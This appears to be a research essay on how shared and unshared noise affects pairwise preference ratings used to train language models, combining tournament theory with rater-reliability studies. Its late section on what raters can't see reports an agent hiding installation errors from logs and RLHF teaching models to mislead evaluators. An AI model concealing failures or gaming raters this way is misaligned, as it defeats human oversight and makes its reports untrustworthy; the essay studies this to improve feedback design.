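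As the common shock becomes more variable, individual output becomes a worse guide to effort. Green and Stokey showed that, once the shock is spread widely enough, the best individual contract is a flat wage, which gives no incentive for effort. A contest remains just as effective, and its best design doesn't depend on the shock's distribution, so the employer doesn't need to know how large shocks tend to be. This is still true if some workers have private forecasts of the shock, because knowing that everyone will have a bad year doesn't help a worker finish ahead.

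A larger group also favours the contest. Suppose the employer subtracts the average output of $m$ other workers instead of one opponent's output. Their luck partly averages out, so the error variance is $u + u/m$, and the comparison helps whenever $c$ exceeds $u/m$. In the table's last column, a single opponent raised the variance from 4 to 6. An average over five others would lower it to 3.6. Green and Stokey proved that with enough workers the best contest comes as close as one likes to what an employer could achieve by observing the shock directly. Nalebuff and Stiglitz compare this to a large class taking an exam of unknown difficulty, where the average mark reveals how hard the exam was. (Some reinforcement learning methods subtract a group average from the scores of responses to one prompt.)

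*Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?* (Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux, 2024), a review of this literature, works through a case with a lenient evaluator. Two workers each do well or badly, and when both do badly, the evaluator sometimes records that both did well. The worker with the better record wins a prize, and a coin toss decides ties. Suppose a worker has an 80% chance of doing well by working hard and a 60% chance by slacking. A slacker then wins the prize against a hard worker 40% of the time, however lenient the evaluator is and however correlated the two performances are.

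The lenient evaluator makes the employer pay individual bonuses for bad work recorded as good, but these bonuses can still be cheaper than a contest. By Fleckinger and colleagues' formula, if the two performances are independent, the contest is cheaper only when the evaluator makes this mistake in more than 83% of the cases where both workers do badly. If the performances have a correlation of about 0.6, the threshold falls to 59%. These workers are indifferent to risk, but the employer can't fine them for failure, so the case for individual pay doesn't depend on risk aversion alone.

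### What rank throws away

Holmström argued in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1981) that, in a model of effort and pay, comparing workers is useful only for extracting information, and that "competition per se is worthless." If colleagues' results reveal nothing about the luck a worker faced, the employer should ignore them. If they do reveal something, there may be better ways to use it than a ranking. Green and Stokey credit Holmström with a proof that, in certain cases, the best pay formula needs only a worker's own output and the group's average output.

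A ranking records only who was ahead, not by how much or how good either result was. It also subtracts all of the opponent's output, even when subtracting a fraction of it would be better. Lazear and Rosen use ranks anyway because they can be much cheaper to obtain. A manager's contribution to a firm is hard to measure, but it is easier to decide which of two managers did better.

Nalebuff and Stiglitz recover some of the lost information by letting the employer declare a tie, and pay both workers a middling amount, unless one is ahead by more than a set margin. If luck is as likely to help as to hurt by any given amount, some positive margin always improves on a contest without ties. A small margin barely weakens the incentive to work, and it spares the workers a gamble when their outputs are nearly equal. A rater who may call two responses "about the same" follows a similar rule. However,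 the proof assumes that workers dislike gambling, so it doesn't show that a tie option would improve preference data.

### Shocks that change how much effort matters

In the models so far, a good year adds the same amount to everyone's output. A good year could instead make each hour of work more productive. In Nalebuff and Stiglitz's main model, output is $\theta x + \varepsilon$, where the shock $\theta$ multiplies effort. The difference between two outputs is then

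$$y_1 - y_2 = \theta(x_1 - x_2) + \varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2$$

and the shock doesn't cancel. Suppose worker 1 makes one more unit of effort than worker 2, and each worker's luck follows a bell curve with a variance of 1. The harder worker wins 92% of the time when $\theta$ is 2, 76% when it is 1, and 56% when it is 0.2.

Nalebuff and Stiglitz regard this as an advantage of contests. Their workers see $\theta$ before they decide how hard to work. When effort is productive, it is also more likely to win the prize, so both workers try harder without any change to the pay scheme. If the cost of effort grows with the square of effort, effort in the contest is proportional to $\theta$. Under a piece rate the response is weaker, and workers may work less in a good year because they are earning enough.

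A shock of this kind can also reverse how pay should depend on colleagues' results. Magill and Quinzii (2006), in *Common shocks and relative compensation*, found the exact condition. It depends on how many times more likely a given level of output is when the worker's effort is high than when it is low. If this ratio falls as the common shock becomes more favourable, the worker's pay should fall when colleagues do well, and if the ratio rises, pay should rise when they do well.

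The chances of success in the following table are made up to illustrate the condition.

| | Hard worker succeeds | Slacker succeeds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shock adds to everyone's chances** | | | |
| Bad year | 40% | 10% | 4 |
| Good year | 80% | 50% | 1.6 |
| **Shock makes effort productive** | | | |
| Bad year | 20% | 15% | 1.3 |
| Good year | 80% | 20% | 4 |

When the shock adds to everyone's chances of success, success in a good year is weak evidence of effort, because slackers often succeed too. Colleagues' successes are a sign of a good year, so they should reduce a worker's reward for success. When the shock makes effort productive, success is strong evidence of effort in a good year but mostly luck in a bad one. A successful worker should then get more if colleagues also succeeded, which is the opposite of what happens in a contest. With either kind of shock in the table,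 failure is stronger evidence of slacking in a good year than in a bad one, so colleagues' successes should lower the pay of a worker who failed.

Magill and Quinzii apply this to company bosses, whose stock options in the 1990s paid out more when the whole market rose. This might be sensible if a boss's decisions matter most when the economy is growing, though many economists called it wasteful because the bosses hadn't caused the boom. If the boss's main job is to get the company through hard times, the usual argument for relative pay applies. Holmström also cautions that completely removing the oil price from oil executives' pay would distort their investment decisions, which ought to depend on the oil price.

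A shared influence on two ratings can also be multiplicative. Leniency adds the same amount to both ratings, but rater consistency, meaning how strongly a rater's choices follow real differences in quality, acts as a multiplier like $\theta$. An attentive rater and a distracted one may be equally lenient, yet the better response might win 92% of the attentive rater's comparisons and 56% of the distracted one's. Showing both responses to the same rater doesn't remove this difference in consistency between raters.

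### Contests between chicken farmers

Companies that raise broilers (chickens for meat) through contract growers often pay each grower based on performance relative to other growers. Knoeber and Thurman (1994), in *Testing the Theory of Tournaments*, used production data from such growers to test three predictions of the theory. Raising all the prizes by the same amount should not change performance, because the effort condition includes only the gap between prizes. In contests between growers of unequal ability, the more able growers should take fewer risks. Companies should also try to handicap unequal growers or avoid mixing them. Knoeber and Thurman found evidence consistent with all three predictions. This supports the theory's account of incentives, but none of the predictions is about how much common noise the comparison removes.

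Growers have complained about these contests, and *Regulating Broiler Contracts* attributes much of the discontent to the risk of being grouped with strong competitors. Levy and Vukina (2004), in *The league composition effect in tournaments with heterogeneous players*, show that this risk can matter more than the insurance a contest provides. If the groups stay the same for long enough, growers of unequal ability are better off under piece rates. A grower in a strong group keeps losing to the same people, and this disadvantage doesn't average out as bad weather would.

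### Responses instead of workers

To apply the model to preference feedback, replace the workers with responses and the employer with a developer.

| In the contest | In preference feedback |
|---|---|
| A worker's output | The rater's impression of a response |
| Effort | The quality of the response |
| Common shock | Leniency, the shift in standard and the rater's reaction to the prompt |
| A worker's own luck | The rater's reaction to the response, and momentary error |
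| The prize for the winner | The signal that the developer trains on |

The cancellation of common shocks carries over easily to pairwise comparison of responses to the same prompt, because it requires only two sums that share a term. Other parts of tournament theory carry over less well.

Workers know the prizes and decide how hard to try, while a response is already written when a rater sees it. Both responses usually come from the same model, so there are no rivals adjusting to each other's effort. Lazear and Rosen noted that statisticians' paired comparisons resemble contests, but set that work aside because it deals with samples from fixed populations, where rewards can't affect what anyone produces. Preference data are closer to the statisticians' problem. Incentives come in later, when developers train the language model to earn high scores from the reward model. Developers therefore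 can't use the effort condition to decide how to collect comparisons.

Noise also affects employers and developers differently. An employer has to pay workers to accept the risk it creates, while a developer can collect more ratings to average it out. In the earlier example with $c = 3$ and $u = 1$, using one rater instead of two cut the error variance of the difference from 8 to 2. If errors are independent from one pair of scores to the next, averaging $n$ differences divides the variance by $n$. A developer who wants a variance of 0.1 therefore needs 80 pairs of scores if different raters score the two responses, but only 20 if the same rater scores both.

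The break-even condition $c > u$ applies when an employer wants to estimate one worker's effort and uses the opponent only to estimate the shock. A developer who trains on preferences usually wants to estimate $q_A - q_B$, the difference in quality between two responses. Both responses must then be rated, so B's unshared noise is part of the error whoever does the rating. Here $c$ includes only the noise that comes from the rater. Separate raters give an error variance of $2(c + u)$, and a single rater gives $2u$. The single rater is therefore better whenever $c$ is above zero, even if the shared noise is much smaller than the unshared noise. With $c = 1$ and $u = 3$, an opponent made the employer's estimate worse, but using one rater reduces the developer's error variance from 8 to 6.

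Partial subtraction doesn't help with this target either. Subtracting three quarters of B's score from A's gives an estimate of $q_A - 0.75q_B$, but the developer wants $q_A - q_B$.

The economists' condition, that $c$ exceeds $u$, matters again when a developer wants to know how good response A is by itself, for instance to decide whether to send it to a customer. Whether real raters meet the condition has to be measured. But a rival response is a less reliable guide to the rater's leniency than a rival worker is to the state of the economy. In the basic contest, identical workers make the same effort, so the employer knows what to expect from the opponent. Response B might be excellent or terrible, and a good response can look poor beside an excellent one, as a good chicken grower can in a strong group. If the quality of such responses has a variance of $w$, independent of the rater's noise,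 then judging A against B has an error variance of $2u + w$, and the comparison helps only if $c$ is greater than $u + w$. With $c = 3$, $u = 1$ and $w = 2$, the variance is 4 with or without the comparison.

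## How much rating error does the comparison remove?

The variances in the earlier example, 3 for shared noise and 1 for unshared noise, were made up. Researchers can't estimate the real values from same-prompt choices, but they can measure both kinds of noise if several raters each score the same responses. Generalizability theory, the source of the earlier formula for a score as a sum, has standard methods for this.

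### Relative and absolute error

Suppose the same raters mark several students on the same writing tasks. If a college wants only the best student, a harsh rater does no harm, because the rater lowers everyone's mark. But if the college admits anyone who scores at least 4, the same rater keeps out students who should get in.

Generalizability theory therefore has two measures of error. Relative error includes only what can change the differences between students. Absolute error includes everything that moves a student's score away from the average they would get over all possible tasks and raters. With $n_t$ tasks and $n_r$ raters, the two variances are

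$$\sigma^2_{\text{relative}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{student} \times \text{task}}}{n_t} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{student} \times \text{rater}}}{n_r} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}{n_t n_r}$$

$$\sigma^2_{\text{absolute}} = \sigma^2_{\text{relative}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{task}}}{n_t} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rater}}}{n_r} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{task} \times \text{rater}}}{n_t n_r}$$

The terms with a multiplication sign are interactions, such as when a student does unusually well on one task. Reliability is the variance of the real differences between students, divided by that variance plus the error variance. It runs from 0, when scores are all noise, to 1, when they contain no error.

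*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) applied this to 30 American college students who wrote stories and emails in Chinese. Two trained raters marked each text from 0 to 6. With one story and one rater, the error variance for ranking students (relative error) was 0.220. Judging each student against a fixed standard adds error from differences in task difficulty (0.090) and rater leniency (0.091), which raises the error variance to 0.401 (absolute error). The variance of real differences between students was 0.286, so reliability was 0.57 for ranking students and 0.42 for judging them against a fixed standard.

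When a rater compares two responses to the same prompt, the rater should notice if one answers that prompt unusually well, so this counts as quality, not error. Of the parts of a score defined earlier, relative error then includes only the rater's reaction to the response ($h$) and momentary error ($e$). Absolute error also includes leniency ($\ell$), the rater's reaction to the prompt ($g$), and the prompt effect ($d$).

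### Twelve AI judges and 977 essays

Sunkavalli's August 2026 audit has enough data to separate these terms. Twelve AI judges each scored 977 Brazilian exam essays three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000, with no scores missing. The essays answered eight prompts. The scatter among a judge's three scores for one essay gives the momentary error, and the spread of the judges' overall averages gives the variance of leniency.

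| Component | Symbol | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | $d$ | 836 | 3.5% |
| Essay, within its prompt | $q$ | 13,716 | 56.7% |
| Judge | $\ell$ | 4,048 | 16.7% |
| Judge by prompt | $g$ | 245 | 1.0% |
| Judge by essay | $h$ | 3,471 | 14.3% |
| Replication | $e$ | 1,877 | 7.8% |

The audit doesn't work out what these figures imply for comparing two essays, but the calculation is short. Suppose that two essays answer the same prompt and each gets one score. If a different judge from the panel scores each essay, the error variance of the difference is

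$$2 \times (4{,}048 + 245 + 3{,}471 + 1{,}877) = 19{,}282$$

If one judge scores both, the first two terms cancel, which leaves

$$2 \times (3{,}471 + 1{,}877) = 10{,}696$$

Using a common judge therefore removes about 45% of the error variance. The standard deviation of the error falls from 139 to 103 points. The variance of the real differences is 2 × 13,716 = 27,432, so the reliability of the difference rises from about 0.59 to 0.72. If qualities and errors are normally distributed, the better of two randomly chosen essays gets the higher score 82% of the time instead of 78%.

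The same components give the error variance for the other ways of assigning judges and prompts:

| Who scores what | Error variance of the difference |
|---|---|
| Two judges, two prompts | 20,954 |
| Two judges, one prompt | 19,282 |
| One judge, two prompts | 12,858 |
| One judge, one prompt | 10,696 |

Nearly all the improvement comes from having the same judge rate both responses. Using the same prompt matters little here, probably because the eight prompts all come from one kind of exam. Prompts could matter more for a chatbot, whose users ask for anything from recipes to proofs, though Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found almost no variation between prompts in HelpSteer2's human ratings.

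Repeated scoring can't replace a common judge. Even if two different judges each scored one of the essays thousands of times and averaged the results, the error variance would still be 15,528, because averaging removes only the momentary error. A developer could average many pairs of scores, using new judges each time, but would need 1.8 times as many pairs as with common judges to be equally accurate.

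These judges' shared variance is 4,293 and their unshared variance is 5,348, so they don't meet the economists' condition that shared noise exceed unshared noise. Subtracting a rival essay's score would therefore make it harder to tell how good one essay is by itself.

### What counts as quality

"Essay" in this calculation means the panel's consensus, not true quality. If all 12 judges overrate long essays, the analysis counts that shared bias as a real difference between essays. The individual judges' scores correlated only moderately with the human marks, although errors in the human marks account for some of the disagreement.

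Sunkavalli also tested how much closer correcting for leniency brings the judges' scores to the human ones. Before the correction, the typical difference (the square root of the average squared difference) was 191 points. Estimating each judge's average offset from 100 human-scored essays and subtracting it reduced this to 160, so most of the disagreement wasn't a constant offset.

The reliability figures also depend on how much the essays vary in quality. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, simulated a judge that got 4.72% of its yes-or-no verdicts wrong. At that fixed error rate, a widely used reliability coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how widely the answers varied in quality. Two responses from the same language model may be much more alike than essays by different students. If the essay variance were a quarter as large, reliability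 would rise from 0.26 to 0.39 instead of from 0.59 to 0.72. A common judge would still remove 45% of the error variance, because that share doesn't depend on the variation in quality.

### When there is little leniency to cancel

The calculation compares using the same judge for both responses with using two judges drawn at random from the panel. But many developers use one AI judge for everything, so its leniency is constant and cancels even between responses to different prompts. Sharing a judge reduces error only when the ratings would otherwise come from a mix of raters, model versions or occasions.

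Versions get mixed easily because a provider can replace the model behind a service. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and average severity changed in all five. Scores fell by 133 points from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 and rose by 125 points between two versions of Amazon's Nova Lite. The consensus quality of essays on the same prompt has a standard deviation of about 117 points, so an essay scored after the Sonnet upgrade could lose to a clearly worse one scored before it.

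The instructions have to stay the same too. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, Lin (2026) had language models rate symptoms from interview transcripts with the letters A to D. Reversing the letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", changed the share of people who screened positive by a median of 21 percentage points.

When the raters are trained people, the comparison may have little leniency to remove. Sunkavalli also used four sets of English school essays, each marked by two trained human raters. Their average severity differed by 0.7% to 1.0% of the scale, compared with a spread of 15% to 33% among the AI judges. This gap accounts for less than 1% of the average squared difference between the two people's marks, so having the same person mark both essays in a comparison would have removed almost none of the disagreement.

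That figure may understate how much individual raters differ. Large testing organisations divide essays among many raters. If each of the two sets of marks came from such a pool, lenient and severe raters would have offset each other. The result may also not apply to people who rate chatbots. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish note that testing companies use large pools of carefully trained raters, while AI developers often hire crowd workers, or experts for short projects.

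### Severity that depends on quality

Using the same judge for both responses removes any constant offset in the scores, but a judge's severity can change with the quality of the essay. On the Brazilian essays, the AI judges scored the weakest fifth an average of 62 points above the human marks and the strongest fifth an average of 216 points below them. If those averages held exactly for one essay from each group, and the human marks were 400 points apart, the AI judges' scores would be only 122 points apart.

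Part of this pattern comes from luck in the human marks. The essays with the highest marks include some that were lucky, and a second rater would probably mark those lower even without any bias. To avoid this problem, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one person's marks and compared the AI scores with the other person's. On two of the four sets, all 11 judges tested were still harsher on better essays. Another set showed no such pattern, and on the last it was mostly reversed.

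Where this compression occurs, the judge sees less of the difference in quality and so chooses more randomly. Using the same judge for both responses can't correct this, because the compression affects both scores.

Some rating error is also hard to see in the variance components. Compression common to all the judges makes the essay component smaller. If some judges compress more than others, the difference goes into the judge-by-essay component, which also contains judges' individual tastes and which the comparison does not remove.

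### Ratings of language models' responses

Students wrote the essays, and AI judged them. No published study appears to have measured the same components for people's ratings of ordinary chatbot responses. Part of the difficulty is a lack of data. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* says that public collections of machine-written summaries with repeated human ratings and identifiable raters are extremely limited.

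Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish estimated the severity of each of their 15 raters of news summaries, but not the variance components. After they adjusted for the raters' habits, two models trained on human feedback moved to the top of the ranking. This suggests that leniency matters in practice, but the evidence is weak. Most raters scored the summaries from all 19 sources for each article they read, so their leniency should have affected the systems about equally. They also fitted the adjustment separately for each system, which could itself have changed the order.

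Crowd ratings of conversations don't show how much error the comparison removes either. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, collected ratings of 200 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. On 17 of 18 questions, one formula gave a single rater's reliability as zero, while another gave between 0.12 and 0.30. The researchers attribute the gap to leniency. But both formulas count leniency as error, so their results should be similar, and leniency can't explain the gap.

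The closest match is *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026), in which eight language models expressed the emotion of a sentence in one to five emojis. Three fluent Bangla speakers rated every model's output for 290 sentences on a scale from 1 to 5. The raters' average marks were 2.86, 3.31 and 4.35. Differences in leniency accounted for 29.1% of the variance, and the raters' reactions to particular sentences for another 22.9%. Both cancel when one person compares two outputs for the same sentence. The noise that doesn't cancel includes the residual, which was 32.6% of the variance, and raters' reactions to particular models, which the paper's other figures imply were about 3%. Using the same rater for both outputs would therefore remove about 59% of the error variance.

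The papers in the following table don't calculate the benefit of a common rater, but it can be calculated from their variance components. In Lin, 330 AI raters, made by combining 11 models with different wordings and answer formats, assessed 189 people for depression. The row for Lin treats these people as if they were responses to one prompt.

| Raters and material | Error variance removed | Reliability with different raters | Reliability with a common rater |
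|---|---|---|---|
| 12 AI judges, Brazilian essays (Sunkavalli) | 45% | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| 7 AI judges, Chinese stories (Song and colleagues) | 21% | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| 7 AI judges, Chinese emails (Song and colleagues) | 31% | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 2 people, Chinese stories (Song and colleagues) | 42% | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 2 people, Chinese emails (Song and colleagues) | 41% | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| 3 people, emojis (Sadab and Sakhawat) | 59% | 0.06 | 0.13 |
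| 330 AI raters, depression interviews (Lin) | 77% | 0.11 | 0.34 |

The human rows are rough estimates. With only two people, the variance of leniency is estimated from a single difference between them, and a third person could easily change it. In these estimates, using the same rater for both responses removes between a fifth and three quarters of the error, except with the trained raters of English essays, where it removes less than 1%. The 45% from the 12-judge audit is one value from a wide range, so it may not hold for a developer's own raters.

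Comparison can remove a large percentage of the error and still leave an unreliable judgement. It would remove more than half of the emoji raters' error, but their reliability would still be only 0.13, because the outputs barely differed in quality and the remaining noise was large. Lin found a similar pattern in screening decisions, where two reasonably accurate AI raters disagreed about 40% of people on average, mostly because one was more lenient. A similar group of raters still disagreed about 18% when each had to select the same number of people, which removes the effect of overall leniency.

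## Which rater and context noise is not shared by the two responses?

In Sunkavalli's audit, having one judge score both essays removed 45% of the error variance. The remaining 55% came from the judges' reactions to particular essays ($h$) and from momentary error ($e$). A developer's options for dealing with these errors depend first on whether other raters would make them too.

### What more raters can average out

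Suppose many raters compare responses A and B. The unshared error in one rater's comparison has two parts:

$$(h_{rA} - h_{rB}) + (e_{rA} - e_{rB}) = \mu + \delta_r$$

Here $\mu$ is the average error over all the raters whom the developer might have asked, and $\delta_r$ is this rater's departure from that average. If raters on the whole lean towards A for reasons other than quality, $\mu$ is positive. When $n$ raters score both responses and the developer averages the differences, the result is

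$$(q_A - q_B) + \mu + \frac{1}{n}\sum_r \delta_r$$

If the raters err independently, the variance of the last term is the variance of $\delta$ divided by $n$, so using nine raters instead of one cuts its standard deviation to a third. But adding raters does not change $\mu$. The 55% also leaves out $\mu$, because the audit's figures equate the panel's consensus with quality.

The Bradley-Terry model allows for $\delta$ but not for $\mu$. The derivation by Sun and colleagues requires that the difference between a rater's biases towards A and B is drawn independently from the standard logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of about 1.8. Under this assumption, raters don't lean towards either response on average, and the spread of their errors is the same for every pair.

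This assumption can be consistent for three responses, even though the sum of two independent logistic errors isn't logistic. The bias difference between A and C is the sum of the differences between A and B and between B and C, but Sun and colleagues point out that these two differences aren't independent, because both include the bias for B. If the separate biases follow Gumbel distributions (lopsided bell curves) with the same spread, all three differences are logistic.

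When raters lean one way, the chance of choosing A is a logistic function of $q_A - q_B + \mu$. The model may fit the choices just as well as before, but the reward model learns $\mu$ as if it were quality.

### A rater's own taste

A user asks whether to rent or buy a flat. Response A does the sums and gives a blunt recommendation, and response B gives slightly weaker advice in a warm, reassuring tone. Some raters will like the warmth enough to choose B, and others will find it patronising. These tastes are part of $h$, and they mostly end up in $\delta$ because they vary between raters.

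Raters can also react to what a text is about. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine AI models score social media comments for hatefulness, then tested whether each model was unusually strict or lenient about comments targeting each of 14 groups. Of the 126 combinations of model and group, 82 differed significantly from what the model's overall severity predicted. Chance alone would produce about 13 at a 10% threshold, the loosest they mark. If one of these models compared a comment about Muslims with a comment about gay people, its overall severity would cancel but its reactions to the two groups would not. But the models scored comments one at a time, so the study doesn't show how often such reactions would change a choice.

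Sachdeva and Boudol also tested 90 combinations of model and survey question, such as whether a comment dehumanises its target, and 30 were significant. A pairwise comparison would remove these effects, as long as the rater answers the same question about both comments.

More raters help if their tastes differ. The nine models differed in how they rated comments about Black people, so a mixed panel would average out part of that reaction. But all nine rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than their overall severity predicted, on a scale set by people's ratings. Adding more such models would not remove that bias, just as adding more people from a narrow pool would not remove a bias they share. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of AI judges in several languages, human raters preferred longer responses most often in Hindi, where they chose the longer one as more relevant 85.6% of the time.

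Asking one AI judge ten times averages out only the error that varies from one judgement to the next. A developer who can collect only one judgement per pair can spread the pairs over many raters, so that one rater's preference for warm responses affects a few pairs instead of the whole dataset. This also keeps the errors closer to the independent draws that the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

The Bradley-Terry model understates the difference in quality when raters' tastes split them into two camps. Suppose A leads by one point in quality, but taste adds three points to A for half the raters and subtracts three for the other half. The first half choose A 98% of the time and the second half 12% of the time, so A wins 55% of its comparisons, which the model converts into a lead of only 0.2 points. The effect of taste averages zero across raters, but it gives the errors two humps, where the model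 assumes one.

### Features that sway most raters

Suppose A answers a question correctly in two sentences, while B pads the same answer to two paragraphs and gets one fact wrong. If most raters mistake the padding for thoroughness, their error is part of $\mu$ and favours B.

To measure such leanings, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of responses that differed mainly in one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. A language model rewrote a response to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so both versions were machine rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The reward models and AI judges chose the version with lists 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time. Across all five features, they disagreed with the majority of the human raters in 39.4%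 of cases.

People don't share all of the models' biases. The reward models favored lists about as much as people did, but the AI judges chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The reward models may also have exaggerated small preferences in their training data. When only one of two responses in that data used a list, the human annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time.

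*PRIMEAPE* tests length bias in AI judges using pairs that human raters called a tie but the AI judge didn't. The judge picked the longer response in 68.7% of these pairs, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. If the tied responses were equally good, being longer had the same effect on the judge as a lead of about 0.8 points in the Bradley-Terry model. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer responses much more than people did, but two small models favoured them slightly less than people did.

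The evidence on whether people prefer longer responses is mixed. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that winning responses were systematically longer, and that preference scores were negatively associated with ratings of safety-critical qualities. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that longer responses were only slightly more likely to win in the preference data it examined. Neither result isolates the effect of length, because a longer answer may also contain more useful information.

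If the lean toward the worse response is larger than the quality gap, adding raters makes the majority less likely to choose the better one. Suppose A is one point better than B, B is longer, and the random part of each rater's error has a variance of 2, as in the earlier single-rater example. The table gives the chance that a majority of independent raters chooses A.

| Raters | B's length is worth 0.5 points | B's length is worth 1.5 points |
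|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 36% |
| 3 | 70% | 30% |
| 9 | 81% | 19% |
| 25 | 92% | 8% |
| 101 | 99.8% | 0.2% |

When length is worth half a point, A's lead shrinks to half a point, and a large enough panel nearly always finds the better response. When length is worth one and a half points, the average rater puts B half a point ahead. A single rater then picks the wrong response 64% of the time, and a panel of 101 does so almost every time, usually by a wide margin that looks like strong evidence.

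The bias has to be corrected directly. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs that labelled the padded, vague or flattering version as worse. This cut the reward models' disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, and halved the average difference between how often the models and people chose such versions. Results on a general test of reward models changed little. Such training can overcorrect, however. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that reward models could prefer concise wrong answers to correct ones after developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers.

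### How many judges a panel is worth

Most panels fall somewhere between raters who err independently and raters who all make the same mistake. Let $\kappa$ be the correlation between two raters' errors over many pairs of responses. (The earlier $\rho$ was the correlation between one rater's errors on two responses.) If each rater's error has variance $v$, the average of $n$ raters' errors has variance

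$$\frac{v}{n}\left[1 + (n-1)\kappa\right]$$

A panel of $n$ raters gives the same variance as $n/[1 + (n-1)\kappa]$ independent raters. Statisticians call this number the effective sample size, and it can't exceed $1/\kappa$ no matter how large the panel is.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measures $\kappa$ for AI judges choosing between two responses. The main panel had ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two sets of instructions each. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so together they were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Three stronger models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 92% of the time on average. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56 even though the models came from different companies, so the three were worth only 1.4 independent judges.

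Part of this correlation could come from hard pairs, on which every judge is likely to make mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tried to control for this. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and 100 people had labelled each item. Given each model's error rates and how much people disagreed about each item, the models' majority vote should have been right about 94% of the time if their errors were independent. It was right 72% of the time, hardly better than the best single model. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would produce less than one such item. The panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and by the formula a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most 2.6. A check on pairs of responses gave a similar figure, 2.0.

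Ignoring the correlation makes weak evidence look strong. In samples of 100 pairs from one category of a public benchmark, Hossain and colleagues found a significant difference between responses 79% of the time when they treated every vote as separate evidence, but 52% of the time when they counted each pair once. Counting each pair once corrects the overconfidence but doesn't remove the bias, which can also go unnoticed when the judges agree. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *JudgmentBench*, a study of how lawyers evaluate legal work, that raters may agree because they all respond to the same surface features.

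Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of pairs with trusted answers to find where the judges make the same mistakes. They also added five small, weaker models to six strong ones, which raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the three models from different companies reached 93.3% by themselves, so more independence didn't always mean more accuracy.

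### What the rater can't see

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies feedback from people who see only part of what an AI system did. In one example, an AI agent has to install some software, and the rater sees only a log. In run A the installation fails and the log shows the error message. In run B it also fails, but the agent has used a command that discards error messages, so the log looks clean.

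They assume that the rater considers everything that could have produced the log, averages the quality of those possibilities weighted by how likely each seems, and then chooses by the Bradley-Terry rule. A clean log could mean that the agent hid a failure or that it never attempted the installation. Suppose the quality is 0 if the agent never attempts the installation, −2 if it fails openly, and −3 if it fails and hides the error. A rater who thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure values the clean log at 0.2 × (−3) + 0.8 × 0 = −0.6. Run B, which has the clean log, then appears 1.4 points better than run A, although it is 1 point worse, and the rater chooses it 80% of the time. The rater would prefer run A only if they put the chance of a hidden failure above two thirds.

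The rater's reaction $h$ to run B is 2.4 points too favourable. If both runs had hidden the same failure, both would get those 2.4 points and the error would cancel. Here only run B gets them, and everyone who sees the same log with similar suspicions will make the same mistake, so the error belongs to $\mu$ and breaks the Bradley-Terry assumption. We could reduce it by showing one rater the full record, but not by adding a hundred raters.

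Training on such choices rewards whatever looks best in the log. Lang and colleagues considered cases where the same events always produce the same log, the behaviour that looks best isn't the best, and the best behaviour doesn't look best. They proved that the best-looking behaviour must then have at least one of two faults compared with the best behaviour. The first is deceptive inflation, where it looks better partly because raters overestimate it more, as with the hidden error. The second is overjustification, where the system gives up real quality to stop raters from underestimating its work. For example, if a program prints nothing when an installation succeeds, a suspicious rater may think the agent skipped the job. The agent then learns to print long logs that the rater would rather not read.

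If the developer knows what raters can see and what they assume about the rest, the reward model can correct for this. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated raters whose beliefs they knew exactly. It produced the best behaviour in three of four cases, though they attributed one of the three to luck. Ordinary training produced it in none. Even perfect knowledge of the rater may not be enough. For example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was ready to discard errors, so raters' choices reveal only an average value for the two possibilities. Real raters' beliefs are also unknown and vary between people. A developer can instead pay for full records on some of the comparisons, or let raters question the system about what they can't see.

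A similar problem arises when a rater could in principle check a claim but lacks the time or skill. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) had people judge whether a model's answers were correct, before and after the model was trained on human preferences. Their error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% on questions and from 31.3% to 45.7% on programming tasks, mainly because they accepted more wrong answers. An average error rate above 50% means that there are at least some answers that most people misjudge, and a majority vote would get those wrong too.

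### Lapses and changing standards

The term $e$ includes errors that arise when a rater's attention or interpretation changes between the two responses. For example, a rater might read response A carefully, take a phone call, and then skim response B and miss a wrong date. Or they might read A as advice for a beginner, then decide before reading B that the user must be an expert.

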